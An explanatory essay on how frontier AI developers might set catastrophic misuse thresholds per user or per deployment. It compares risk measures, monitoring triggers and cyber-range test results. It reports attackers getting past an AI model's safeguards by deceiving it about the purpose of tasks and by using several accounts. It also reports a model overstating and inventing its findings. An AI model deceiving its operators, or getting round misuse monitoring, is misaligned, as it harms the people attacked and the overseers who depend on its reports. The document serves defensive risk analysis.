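# Setting catastrophic misuse thresholds for frontier AI, per user or per deployment

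## What a misuse threshold is and why its unit matters

A misuse threshold for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a limit at which the developer must add protections, narrow access or withdraw the model, because people could otherwise use it to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophes in question are mostly attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons and large cyberattacks. The models are "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company policies built around such limits in late 2023, and more than a dozen developers had policies of their own by mid-2025, by the count in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft.)

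A misuse threshold needs a unit. It can limit how much one user gains from the model, or the total harm expected from all its users. The same product can stay within the first limit and exceed the second.

Take an invented model that adds one in a million to the chance that a person attempting a mass-casualty attack succeeds. A reviewer who considers one attacker at a time will find little to object to, since that person remains almost exactly as likely to fail as before. But suppose that one user in 100,000 makes such an attempt each year, and that a success kills 100,000 people. (These figures are made up too, for easy arithmetic.)

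| Users | Attempts a year | Added chance per attempt | Added successful attacks a year | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The model causes one extra successful attack a century, on average, on the larger service, although it gives each attacker the same help as on the smaller one. Under a limit on the help per attacker, either both services pass or both fail, but under a limit of 100 expected deaths a year for the whole service, only the smaller one passes.

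The weak point of the example is its assumption that attackers are a fixed share of users. Someone set on an attack has more reason than most people to seek out a capable model early, so the first million users might include a good part of all the attackers there will ever be. The increase from the first row to the second would then be far smaller than a thousandfold. A more modest claim still holds, that some of a model's users will have nefarious purposes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on how work to make AI obedient can also make it easier to abuse, treats this as plausible "if not overwhelmingly likely". Once there are several such users, a figure for one attacker no longer gives the risk of the service.

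### Terms

A deployment is one model that a developer offers under one set of access conditions, called the release condition, together with all use of that model. The developer may keep the model for internal use, offer it to vetted users, or sell access through a public API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. It may also publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, for anyone to download and run. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a finer version of vetting, in which only verified users receive answers that could serve both research and weapons.

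A model offered through an API and also released as open weights therefore counts as two deployments, and one may be acceptable when the other is not. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply a multiplier to expected harm: 1 for a public API, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can copy it, retrain it and remove its protections. They offer these multipliers as illustrative priors and acknowledge that this part of their model has the least evidence behind it. No multiplier captures the fact that a provider can withdraw a model from an API within hours, but nobody can recall published weights.

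A user is the person or organisation using the model. An account is the login that the provider sees. An attacker is a person or group trying to cause harm, and one attacker may hold several accounts. A limit on each account therefore restrains an attacker only as far as the provider can link accounts to people. This is one reason *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, recommends requiring proof of identity, such as a passport, before anyone can use a model with strong knowledge of biology.

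The baseline is the risk that would exist if the developer did not deploy the model. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with the same attacker without the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, carry out the same subtraction for a whole deployment:

added risk per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the model − average chance without it)

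The formula averages over how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The bracketed term measures uplift for one attacker, and the full product measures the effect of the whole deployment. Clymer and colleagues call the product "uplift" too. This usage is common, so it is worth checking which of the two a writer means by "low uplift" in a safety document. The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it understates the added risk if a capable model leads more people to try.

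Developers disagree about the baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. Some fix it at a date, such as 2023, while others compare each new model with whatever is already available. The Frontier Model Forum describes problems with both. A fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage while rivals go ahead with weaker protections, and it ignores changes in the world that are unrelated to AI. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up although no single one crosses a limit. If each of ten successive models raises risk by 10% over the one before, all ten stay within a 10% limit, but total risk rises to about 2.6 times its starting level. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) reject the moving baseline outright for open-weight releases because these can't be undone.

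A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder or stops it. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, runs automated classifiers over requests and answers, checks users' identities, suspends and then bans suspicious accounts, and pays people who report weaknesses.

### Three kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do or help someone do, without reference to the number of users. One example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", which Meta counts among the abilities that could make a threat scenario possible.

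A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes such thresholds as the most directly linked to effects on society, but hard to put into practice because reliable estimates are difficult to produce for a general-purpose technology. It compares AI with aviation, where regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. That cap is based on long records, which AI lacks. The cap also states its unit, so it is clear that the limit applies to each hour flown and that total accidents will rise if people fly more.

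A usage trigger is a level of observed suspicious use that sets off a response. It can apply to one account, which the provider then suspends, or to the whole service.

Most company policies rely on capability thresholds. A decent argument for them is that capabilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate, and that a capability limit avoids combining one uncertain likelihood with another. But as Raman and colleagues point out, a capability limit still implies a tolerance for risk. Because that tolerance is implicit, a company can set the limit without stating how many attackers it assumed.

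### How the three connect

The three should be linked, starting from the tolerated risk. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model will accept one added successful attack in 1,000 years. With 10,000 attempts a year, the limit on uplift is one in ten million per attempt. The model's uplift is ten times that, so safeguards must remove nine-tenths of it. With ten attempts a year, the limit is one in 10,000 per attempt, and the model is a hundred times below it even without safeguards.

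No experiment could detect an uplift of one in ten million, since it would need many millions of participants. Developers therefore use a testable substitute, such as whether the model can help a novice complete a stage where novices usually fail. This substitute is the capability threshold, and deriving it from the tolerated risk involves most of the guesswork. Anterola and colleagues tried to do this for two domains, using risk models to inform capability limits. They found the exercise feasible but very uncertain for cyberattacks, and concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number.

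In practice, developers tend to start with a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which, once a model crosses that threshold, the developer asks whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. This order is sensible because most models never cross the threshold, which saves effort. But if the developer set the threshold without a tolerated risk in mind, a model can do damage across a large user base without crossing it, and the developer never assesses whether that risk is acceptable.

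Clymer and colleagues give an example of the later links. Their developer first turns a qualitative risk level into a number, T, such as expected deaths per year. It releases the model only if estimated risk with safeguards is below T. It keeps testing after release, and if estimated risk is heading past T, it has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. A month would be enough in one of their simulations, where the safeguards fail completely but risk takes three months to reach T because an attacker still needs a long time to do the work. They admit that the argument does not hold for harms someone could cause in a few days.

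Usage triggers test whether the assumptions above hold in the real service. In an example from a Redwood Research essay, an attacker needs 100 queries, and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each harmful one. The chance of getting through all 100 unnoticed is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the provider stops 99.4% of attackers in time. But with 200 attackers, about one gets through on average (200 × 0.006). The essay therefore proposes two triggers. After one confirmed case of attempted bioterrorism, the provider bans the user and reports them to the authorities. If more than three criminal investigations are open at once, the provider must shut down the service for biology questions or make its monitoring much more reliable.

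The second trigger is reliable only if the catch rate is accurate. Three open cases mean that almost no attackers have gone undetected if monitoring stops 99.4% of them, but suggest three more unseen cases if it stops only half. The calculation also treats the 100 queries as independent chances of being caught, although an attacker who gets past the monitors once may well do so again.

### Where the demand came from

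Much of the pressure to state such limits dates from the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to name the point at which severe risks become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations then agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own.

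The companies did not agree on a unit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA archive copy, 2024) allows them to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors. They must explain how they chose their thresholds, and it must be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. The phrase "risks posed by a model or system" suggests a limit on the deployment as a whole. But a company can meet the commitments with a capability threshold that ignores the number of users, and two companies can both meet them with limits that nobody can compare. Anterola and colleagues found that this was still the case in July 2026 and worry that it invites a race to the bottom.

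### The decisions, in order

Setting a misuse threshold involves the following decisions. Their order matters because a developer who starts with, for example, the limit on a single account cannot tell how strict that limit should be.

1. Which harms the threshold covers, and whether one attacker can cause each of them or only many acts together.
2. How to measure risk: by expected harm, for instance, or by a measure that looks only at the worst outcomes.
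3. Which baseline to subtract, and whether it moves.
4. How much added risk to tolerate from the whole deployment, and who decides. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, itself holds that this takes public debate and cannot rest with developers alone.
5. How much the model helps one attacker, and which estimate counts. Raman and colleagues describe two options: the average estimate has to fall below the limit, or the upper end of its confidence interval does. The second is stricter, and it gives the developer a reason to run larger studies.
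6. How many attackers to expect under the planned release condition, and how often safeguards will fail against that many.
7. Which limits on single accounts and on the whole service will together keep the total within the risk tolerated in step 4.
8. Who checks the result, and what follows a breach. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, because a company may underestimate its risks, on purpose or otherwise, to stay below its own limit.

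## Sorting harms by how many users it takes to cause them

A concentrated harm is a catastrophe that one person or small group can cause. A diffuse harm becomes catastrophic only when many smaller acts add up. What a developer has to limit depends on the kind of harm, because a cap on total misuse does little to stop one capable group, while thousands of people committing minor crimes can cause a diffuse harm even if each stays under a per-user cap.

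Ryan Greenblatt draws this distinction in the Redwood Research essay on managing misuse, using bioterrorism and cybercrime as examples. His bioterrorists are a small team without top experts. They get stuck on the practical work, and human experts would refuse to help, so a model that answers their questions supplies the expertise they lack. Greenblatt assumes they would need hundreds of queries, possibly thousands, because he pictures many hours of advice. He adds that he is not a biosecurity expert and can't be sure of this.

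Cybercrime has no such shortage of skill, since thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay. A model that is not far better than they are does harm mostly by making their labour cheaper. Greenblatt suggests that if the goal is to keep cybercrime damage under 100 million dollars, it might be enough to keep criminal queries to 100,000 or fewer. That implies 1,000 dollars of damage per query. He offers no data for this figure, and it looks high for a single chatbot answer, which might save a criminal a few minutes. If the true figure is lower, the limit of 100,000 is stricter than it needs to be.

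The history of biological and chemical terrorism gives some support to his picture of the small team. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks are extremely rare because people with the skill seldom have the motive. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had the motive and had made the nerve agent, but it bungled the release and killed 14 people when it might have killed hundreds. In the same article, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries about malicious but otherwise average people who could rent the intelligence they lack. If the model's help were good enough, one such person could carry out an attack.

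### Harm as a function of one attacker's use

Let *q* be the number of harmful queries that one attacker gets answered in a year across all their accounts. Let *h(q)* be the harm those answers add to the baseline. The added harm from the whole deployment is the sum of *h(q)* over all attackers.

In the biological case, *h* is roughly a step. It is zero while *q* is below some number *k*, and an enormous amount *D* from there on:

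h(q) = 0 if q < k, and h(q) = D if q ≥ k

In the cybercrime case, *h* is roughly a straight line, with a constant damage *c* per query:

h(q) = c × q

The sum over all attackers is then *c* times the total number of harmful queries, regardless of who makes them. The table compares the two, using an invented value of 500 queries for *k* and Greenblatt's implied value of 1,000 dollars for *c*.

| Attackers | Queries each | Total queries | Harm if *h* is a step at 500 | Harm if *h* is a line at $1,000 a query |
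|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | None | $100 million |
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 200 catastrophes | $100 million |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1 catastrophe | $500,000 |

When harm follows a step, the total number of harmful queries is nearly useless as a guide. The same 100,000 queries can cause either nothing or 200 catastrophes, depending on how they are divided among users, and a service with only 500 harmful queries may still produce one. The developer therefore has to keep each attacker below *k*. When harm follows a line, the queries do the same harm whether they come from 1,000 criminals or 200, so the developer has to keep the total down. A limit on each account may still help, but only by reducing that total.

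In practice, the amount of help needed to cause harm varies between attackers. A trained biologist needs less advice than an amateur, so a limit set for the typical attacker will be too loose for a skilled one. The number of attackers still matters, because some of them will get past the safeguards.

A user's first few queries can also do the most damage, a case Greenblatt does not discuss. For example, a fraudster may gain a lot from one good script but very little from the fiftieth version of it. Suppose each user's harm grows with the square root of *q*. Then 10,000 queries from one person do 100 units of harm, while the same 10,000 spread evenly over 100 people do 1,000 units. In this case even the total number of queries is a misleading measure of harm, so the developer needs to know how many people are misusing the service.

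### One field can hold both classes

The labels "concentrated" and "diffuse" apply to scenarios, meaning a particular attacker pursuing a particular harm, rather than to whole domains. Greenblatt's examples could lead readers to label all of biology "concentrated" and all of cyber "diffuse".

Cyber misuse includes mass fraud, where each victim loses a modest sum and any catastrophe lies in the total. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a separate method for measuring how models assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. But cyber misuse also includes an attack on a power station or a water supply, which one group could carry out and which might kill people within hours. OpenAI defines its most serious level of cyber capability, called Critical, partly by whether a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets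 when given only a high-level goal. Such an attack would take only one user and one instruction, so a limit on total criminal queries would be unsuitable for preventing it.

Biological harms divide in the same way. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer. That toll is far below the level that most misuse thresholds treat as catastrophic. If a model made attacks of that size common, the harm would be diffuse, and a threshold written only for an engineered pandemic would not cover it.

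A developer who classifies whole fields will therefore leave a gap in each one. Listing scenarios first and classifying them one at a time avoids this, even though several will share the same capability test.

### When a few answers are enough

Greenblatt's plan for stopping bioterrorists by monitoring depends on *k* being large. He concedes in a footnote that between one and 30 queries could be dangerous if the model occasionally gives a really good idea or points to exactly the right source. He doubts that this would help a bioterrorist much, but says it might be a crux.

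The first reader to comment on the essay argued that some specialised systems may already outdo human experts, as in protein folding, and that a similar model for toxic substances could make headway on a very broad request at the first attempt. Such a model would also attract more capable attackers. A state has little reason to trick a model that is only as good as a human expert, because it can hire the expert, but it has strong reason to target one that is better.

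Greenblatt agreed that this "seems right", but replied that general models may become that strong only after AI has transformed the world in other ways. Before then, he argued, the danger would come mainly from narrow scientific tools, where the provider could have a person check every request. That second point is weaker now, because most biological design tools are open source and lack safeguards, as Transformer reports, so there is often no provider to check requests. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that within a few years AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, using software tools) will run such design tools for ordinary users and explain the results in plain language. A very large number of people would then be able to use the narrow tools through a general model.

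The function is still a step, so the harm is not diffuse, but *k* falls from several hundred to a handful. At his 5% chance of catching each query, monitoring would stop only about 40% of attackers who needed ten answers. When *k* is that small, watching users and banning them comes too late for most attackers, so the developer has to stop the first dangerous answer or decide beforehand who may ask.

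### When one operator can do the work of a crowd

Cyber misuse poses a harder problem for the distinction. Greenblatt's line stays harmless for each individual because a person can type only a limited number of queries. At 100 queries a day, a criminal would need almost three years to reach 100,000, while software sending two requests a second would take about 14 hours.

At least one group has worked this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation detected in mid-September 2025, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the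 AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at several operations a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators misled the model about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate by itself.

If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, provided the model does its share as well as they would have. But Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. GTG-1002 was also a well-funded professional team. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now do the same, but this is a forecast, and the company could see only what happened on its own service. The case is good evidence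 that a model can cut the number of people needed by a factor of about five, but it doesn't show that one amateur could replace a whole team.

The group also used several accounts, which Anthropic banned over ten days as its investigators identified them. Counting queries per account would therefore have understated the size of the operation.

AISI's 2026 tests are relevant to how much further the number of people needed could fall. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks contain deliberate weaknesses. "Zero Energy", the hardest range to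 date, has stronger security and no planted route in.

| Range | Results reported | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
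| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May figures, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

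The price of a run matters as much as its success rate in judging how many users it takes to cause a harm. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars. One operator with 17,000 dollars could pay for about 100 such runs at once and leave them mostly unattended.

That operator would have a harder time outside the laboratory, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company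 networks unaided. But AISI expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide would improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so none of these figures shows uplift. A cyber range also leaves out parts of a crime that people still have to do, such as choosing victims and turning stolen data into money.

The tests also suggest that the query is a poor unit. Runs on The Last Ones may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). If a chat question and its answer take about 1,000 tokens, a run of that length handles as much text as 100,000 queries, which is Greenblatt's entire allowance for the service. Yet the operator may have typed a single instruction. Neither count measures the harm, because an agent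 spends much of its effort on dead ends and on rereading its own notes. Hours of skilled human work replaced would be a steadier unit, and AISI has attempted to measure this, estimating 20 hours for The Last Ones.

A harm is concentrated whenever *h*(*q*ₘₐₓ) is at least *C*, where *q*ₘₐₓ is the most use that one attacker could obtain and direct, and *C* is the harm that counts as a catastrophe. The class therefore depends on *q*ₘₐₓ and *C* as well as the shape of *h*. A step meets the condition easily, and a line also meets it once agents make *q*ₘₐₓ large enough. For cyberattacks on companies, a developer in late 2026 can no longer assume that *q*ₘₐₓ stays small, and should limit both individual and total use. Neither limit will work on open weights, because the developer sees no accounts or queries, and Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

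### Sorting a scenario

Four questions are enough to place most scenarios.

1. Who is the attacker, and how much harm would count as a catastrophe?
2. Could one attacker do that much harm with all the use of the model they could obtain and direct, agents included? If so, the harm is concentrated.
3. If it is concentrated, how much use would the attacker need? Hundreds of exchanges leave time for monitoring, but a handful means that the provider must control access beforehand.
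4. If one attacker could not do it, how many would it take, and could the deployment plausibly have that many? If it could, the harm is diffuse and the developer must limit the total.

The answers hold for one model under one release condition, and the developer should go through them again when either changes.

A small group without experts might try to start an epidemic using a chat model on a public API. One group could cause the catastrophe, defined here as thousands of deaths, so the harm is concentrated. If the group needs hundreds of answers, as Greenblatt assumes, monitoring and bans are worthwhile. If tests on the next model suggest that ten answers would be enough, the harm is still concentrated, but the provider should let only vetted users ask about the subject.

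Suppose that criminals use the same model to defraud pensioners, that the threshold for catastrophe is $100 million a year in added losses, and that the model lets each criminal steal an extra $20,000 a year (an invented figure). It would take 5,000 criminals to reach the threshold. A service with hundreds of millions of users could well have that many, so the harm is diffuse, and a strict limit on the worst few accounts would hardly reduce it. If agents let each criminal run ten times as many frauds, it would still take 500 criminals. For one criminal to reach the threshold alone, the model would have to multiply that $20,000 by 5,000, and the criminal would run short of bank accounts to receive the money long before then.

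## Choosing the risk measure

Once a developer has classified a scenario as concentrated or diffuse, it needs a quantity to limit. The harm people do with a service varies from year to year, so any single figure has to summarize a range of possible annual totals. Different summary measures can rank the same two services in opposite orders.

Consider two hypothetical services. Criminals who use service A kill 1,000 people every year, one victim at a time. With service B, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses it to kill 10 million people, and in all other years nobody dies. Let *L* be the number of deaths in a year.

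### Six measures applied to the same two services

Expected harm is the sum over possible outcomes of probability times harm:

E[L] = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

For A, this is 1 × 1,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. For B, it is 0.0001 × 10,000,000, which is also 1,000.

A developer could instead limit the probability that the year's harm reaches a stated severity *s*, written P(L ≥ s). If *s* is 1,000 deaths, A reaches it every year and B once in 10,000 years. If *s* is a million deaths, A never reaches it and B still does once in 10,000 years. The choice of *s* therefore decides which service looks worse. Harm beyond *s* doesn't affect the probability, so B would score the same if its attack killed a billion people.

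A frequency-severity curve, or F-N curve, shows the risk at every severity. F(N) is the expected number of events a year that each kill *N* or more people. For A, F(1) is 1,000 and F(2) is zero, because no single crime kills two people. For B, F(N) is 0.0001 at every *N* up to 10 million. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph, and a service fails if its curve rises above the line anywhere.

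A quantile, which banks call value at risk (VaR), is the level that the year's harm stays within with a chosen probability α:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

With α at 99%, A's quantile is 1,000 deaths and B's is zero, because nobody dies under B in 99.99% of years. If α rises to 99.995%, B's quantile is 10 million deaths.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average harm in the worst years, for example the worst 1%:

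CVaR_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, for u from α to 1

For A, this is again 1,000. For B, the worst 1% of a million years is 10,000 years, of which 100 contain the attack. The average over those 10,000 years is 100 × 10 million / 10,000, or 100,000 deaths per year.

Uplift over baseline is the difference the model makes to any of these measures. Suppose that without the model, A's criminals would have killed 800 people and the yearly chance of B's attack would have been 1 in 20,000.

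| Measure | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 or more deaths in a year | 100% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a million or more deaths in a year | 0 | 0.01% |
| Attacks a year that kill at least one person, F(1) | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| Attacks a year that each kill at least a million | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 99% quantile | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | 1,000 | 100,000 |
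| Added expected deaths, with the invented baselines | 200 | 500 |

In relative terms, the model raises expected deaths by 25% for A and 100% for B. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Uplift also depends on the underlying measure. B's 99% quantile is zero with and without the model, so uplift in the quantile is zero even though the model doubles the chance of the attack.

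CVaR implicitly gives deaths in rare catastrophes more weight than deaths in ordinary years. All of B's harm falls in the worst 1% of years, so its CVaR is 100 times its expected harm, while A's CVaR equals its expected harm. A developer who replaces a limit of 1,000 expected deaths with a CVaR limit of 1,000 in effect counts one death in a rare catastrophe as much as 100 deaths in ordinary years. The factor of 100 comes from the conventional choice of the worst 1% of years. Choosing the worst 0.1% would make it 1,000.

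### What adds up across users

To divide a deployment's risk limit into limits for each user, a developer needs a risk measure that can be summed across users. Suppose that 200 attackers use a service, and that each has a 0.5% chance a year of killing 1,000 people. They may succeed or fail independently, or they may all succeed or fail together, for example because a single flaw in the safeguards lets everyone through.

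| Measure | One attacker | Sum of 200 such figures | Whole service, independent | Whole service, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks a year that each kill at least 1,000 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of 1,000 or more deaths in a year | 0.5% | 100% | 63% | 0.5% |
| 99% quantile | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | 500 | 100,000 | about 4,400 | 100,000 |

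Expected harm adds up exactly in both cases, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. A limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the service can be divided into five for each attacker, or ten for half of them and none for the rest. Limits can also be combined. According to Koessler and colleagues, the American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The frequencies in an F-N curve also add up, provided each attack belongs to one attacker.

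The quantile fails badly as a per-user measure because it is zero for each attacker alone. All 200 would pass even a limit of zero deaths, while the quantile for the service is 4,000. If the attackers instead succeed or fail together, with success killing 200,000 people at once, the quantile for the service falls to zero. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) explains the general problem for banks. Value at risk, which is a quantile, is not subadditive, so the figure for the whole can exceed the sum of the figures for its parts. Expected shortfall (CVaR) is subadditive, so the figure for the whole cannot exceed that sum. A developer could therefore safely divide a CVaR limit among users, but if attackers succeed independently, the limits would be about 23 times stricter than necessary.

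Financial mathematicians can also divide CVaR exactly. Under a method called Euler allocation, each part of a portfolio receives its average loss in the years when the total is at its worst:

share of i = E[Xᵢ | L ≥ VaR_α(L)]

*Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) gives this formula for continuous losses. The shares sum to the CVaR of the whole, and *Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) reports that for a measure like CVaR, no part's share exceeds its stand-alone figure. In the example, each attacker's share is about 22 deaths if the attackers succeed independently and 500 if they succeed together. Because a user's share depends on what everyone else is doing, it is a poor basis for a fixed limit on an account. A provider could still use it to find which groups of users contribute most to the worst years.

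The probability of reaching a severity can't be summed across users either. No single user of service A kills 1,000 people, so that probability is zero for each of them, but the service's total reaches 1,000 deaths every year. A developer can add up uplift figures for individual attackers, such as two percentage points, only after multiplying each one by the number of attempts and the harm per success.

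### Limits for one exposed person and for society

Nuclear and industrial safety regulators often set one limit on risk to the person most at risk and another on risk to society. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of "individual and social risk". The report led to guidelines on both.

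HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives separate limits for individuals and for society. The limit on an individual's yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The limit for society applies to single accidents at a major industrial site, where a yearly chance of more than 1 in 5,000 of an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable.

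HSE notes that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society will not accept. In a world of 8 billion people, Services A and B, for example, each give the average person a one in 8 million chance of death per year, well inside the broadly acceptable range.

Both would also pass the limit for society as HSE states it, since none of A's crimes kills 50 people and B's disaster has a frequency of only 1 in 10,000 a year. That limit is a single point on the F-N graph, so the result for larger disasters depends on how the line is drawn from there. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn HSE circular on major chemical sites, assumes a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so that an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. At 10 million deaths, that line allows one event in a billion years, and B's disaster is 100,000 times as frequent. This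 is only an illustration, because HSE based its criterion on industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not be valid for very different hazards.

The slope reflects how much worse a regulator considers one large accident than many small ones with the same total deaths. A slope of −1 means the regulator considers them equally bad. Under the Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe, an accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times rarer. In 1980, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a milder adjustment, a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. If this coefficient is an exponent on the number of deaths per accident, B scores 25,000 and A stays at 1,000. The British circular recommends plain expected deaths because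 research has questioned such adjustments.

Other industries don't share a single risk threshold that AI developers could adopt. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

The label "societal" needs checking as well. The NRC's safety goals include a societal objective for health, but NRC staff (1998) explain that they test it by calculating an average individual risk, whereas for other purposes they sum the risk over everyone nearby. If the population around a reactor doubles, expected deaths double but the average may not change. Similarly, if a misuse limit applied to average harm per user, total harm could grow with the number of users without exceeding the limit.

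The analogy with these rules is only partial, because they protect individuals as possible victims, while a misuse threshold concerns users as possible sources of harm. HSE's individual limits are based on the idea that fairness entitles everyone to a certain level of protection, which is no reason to allow every attacker the same amount of risk.

An industrial site is a closer counterpart to the attacker. HSE's societal risk limit applies to each site separately, so if 1,000 sites only just met it, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years. A limit on each user would likewise leave the total risk across users uncapped. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker, unlike a chemical plant, can search for weaknesses in the rules or open a second account.

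### Whether anyone can estimate the risk well enough

Every measure above needs probabilities, which are hard to estimate without a long record of catastrophes caused with AI. Koessler and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI still think companies should define risk thresholds. Their main argument is that a risk threshold concerns harm itself, while a capability threshold may restrict something that turns out to be harmless. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Separate capability thresholds might allow far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance also prevents a company from seeing a risk estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable.

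A developer could still skew the estimate. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk thresholds increase the temptation to do so, and suggest dividing a scenario into steps and asking separate assessors about each one. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge only the acquisition of materials and another only the release.

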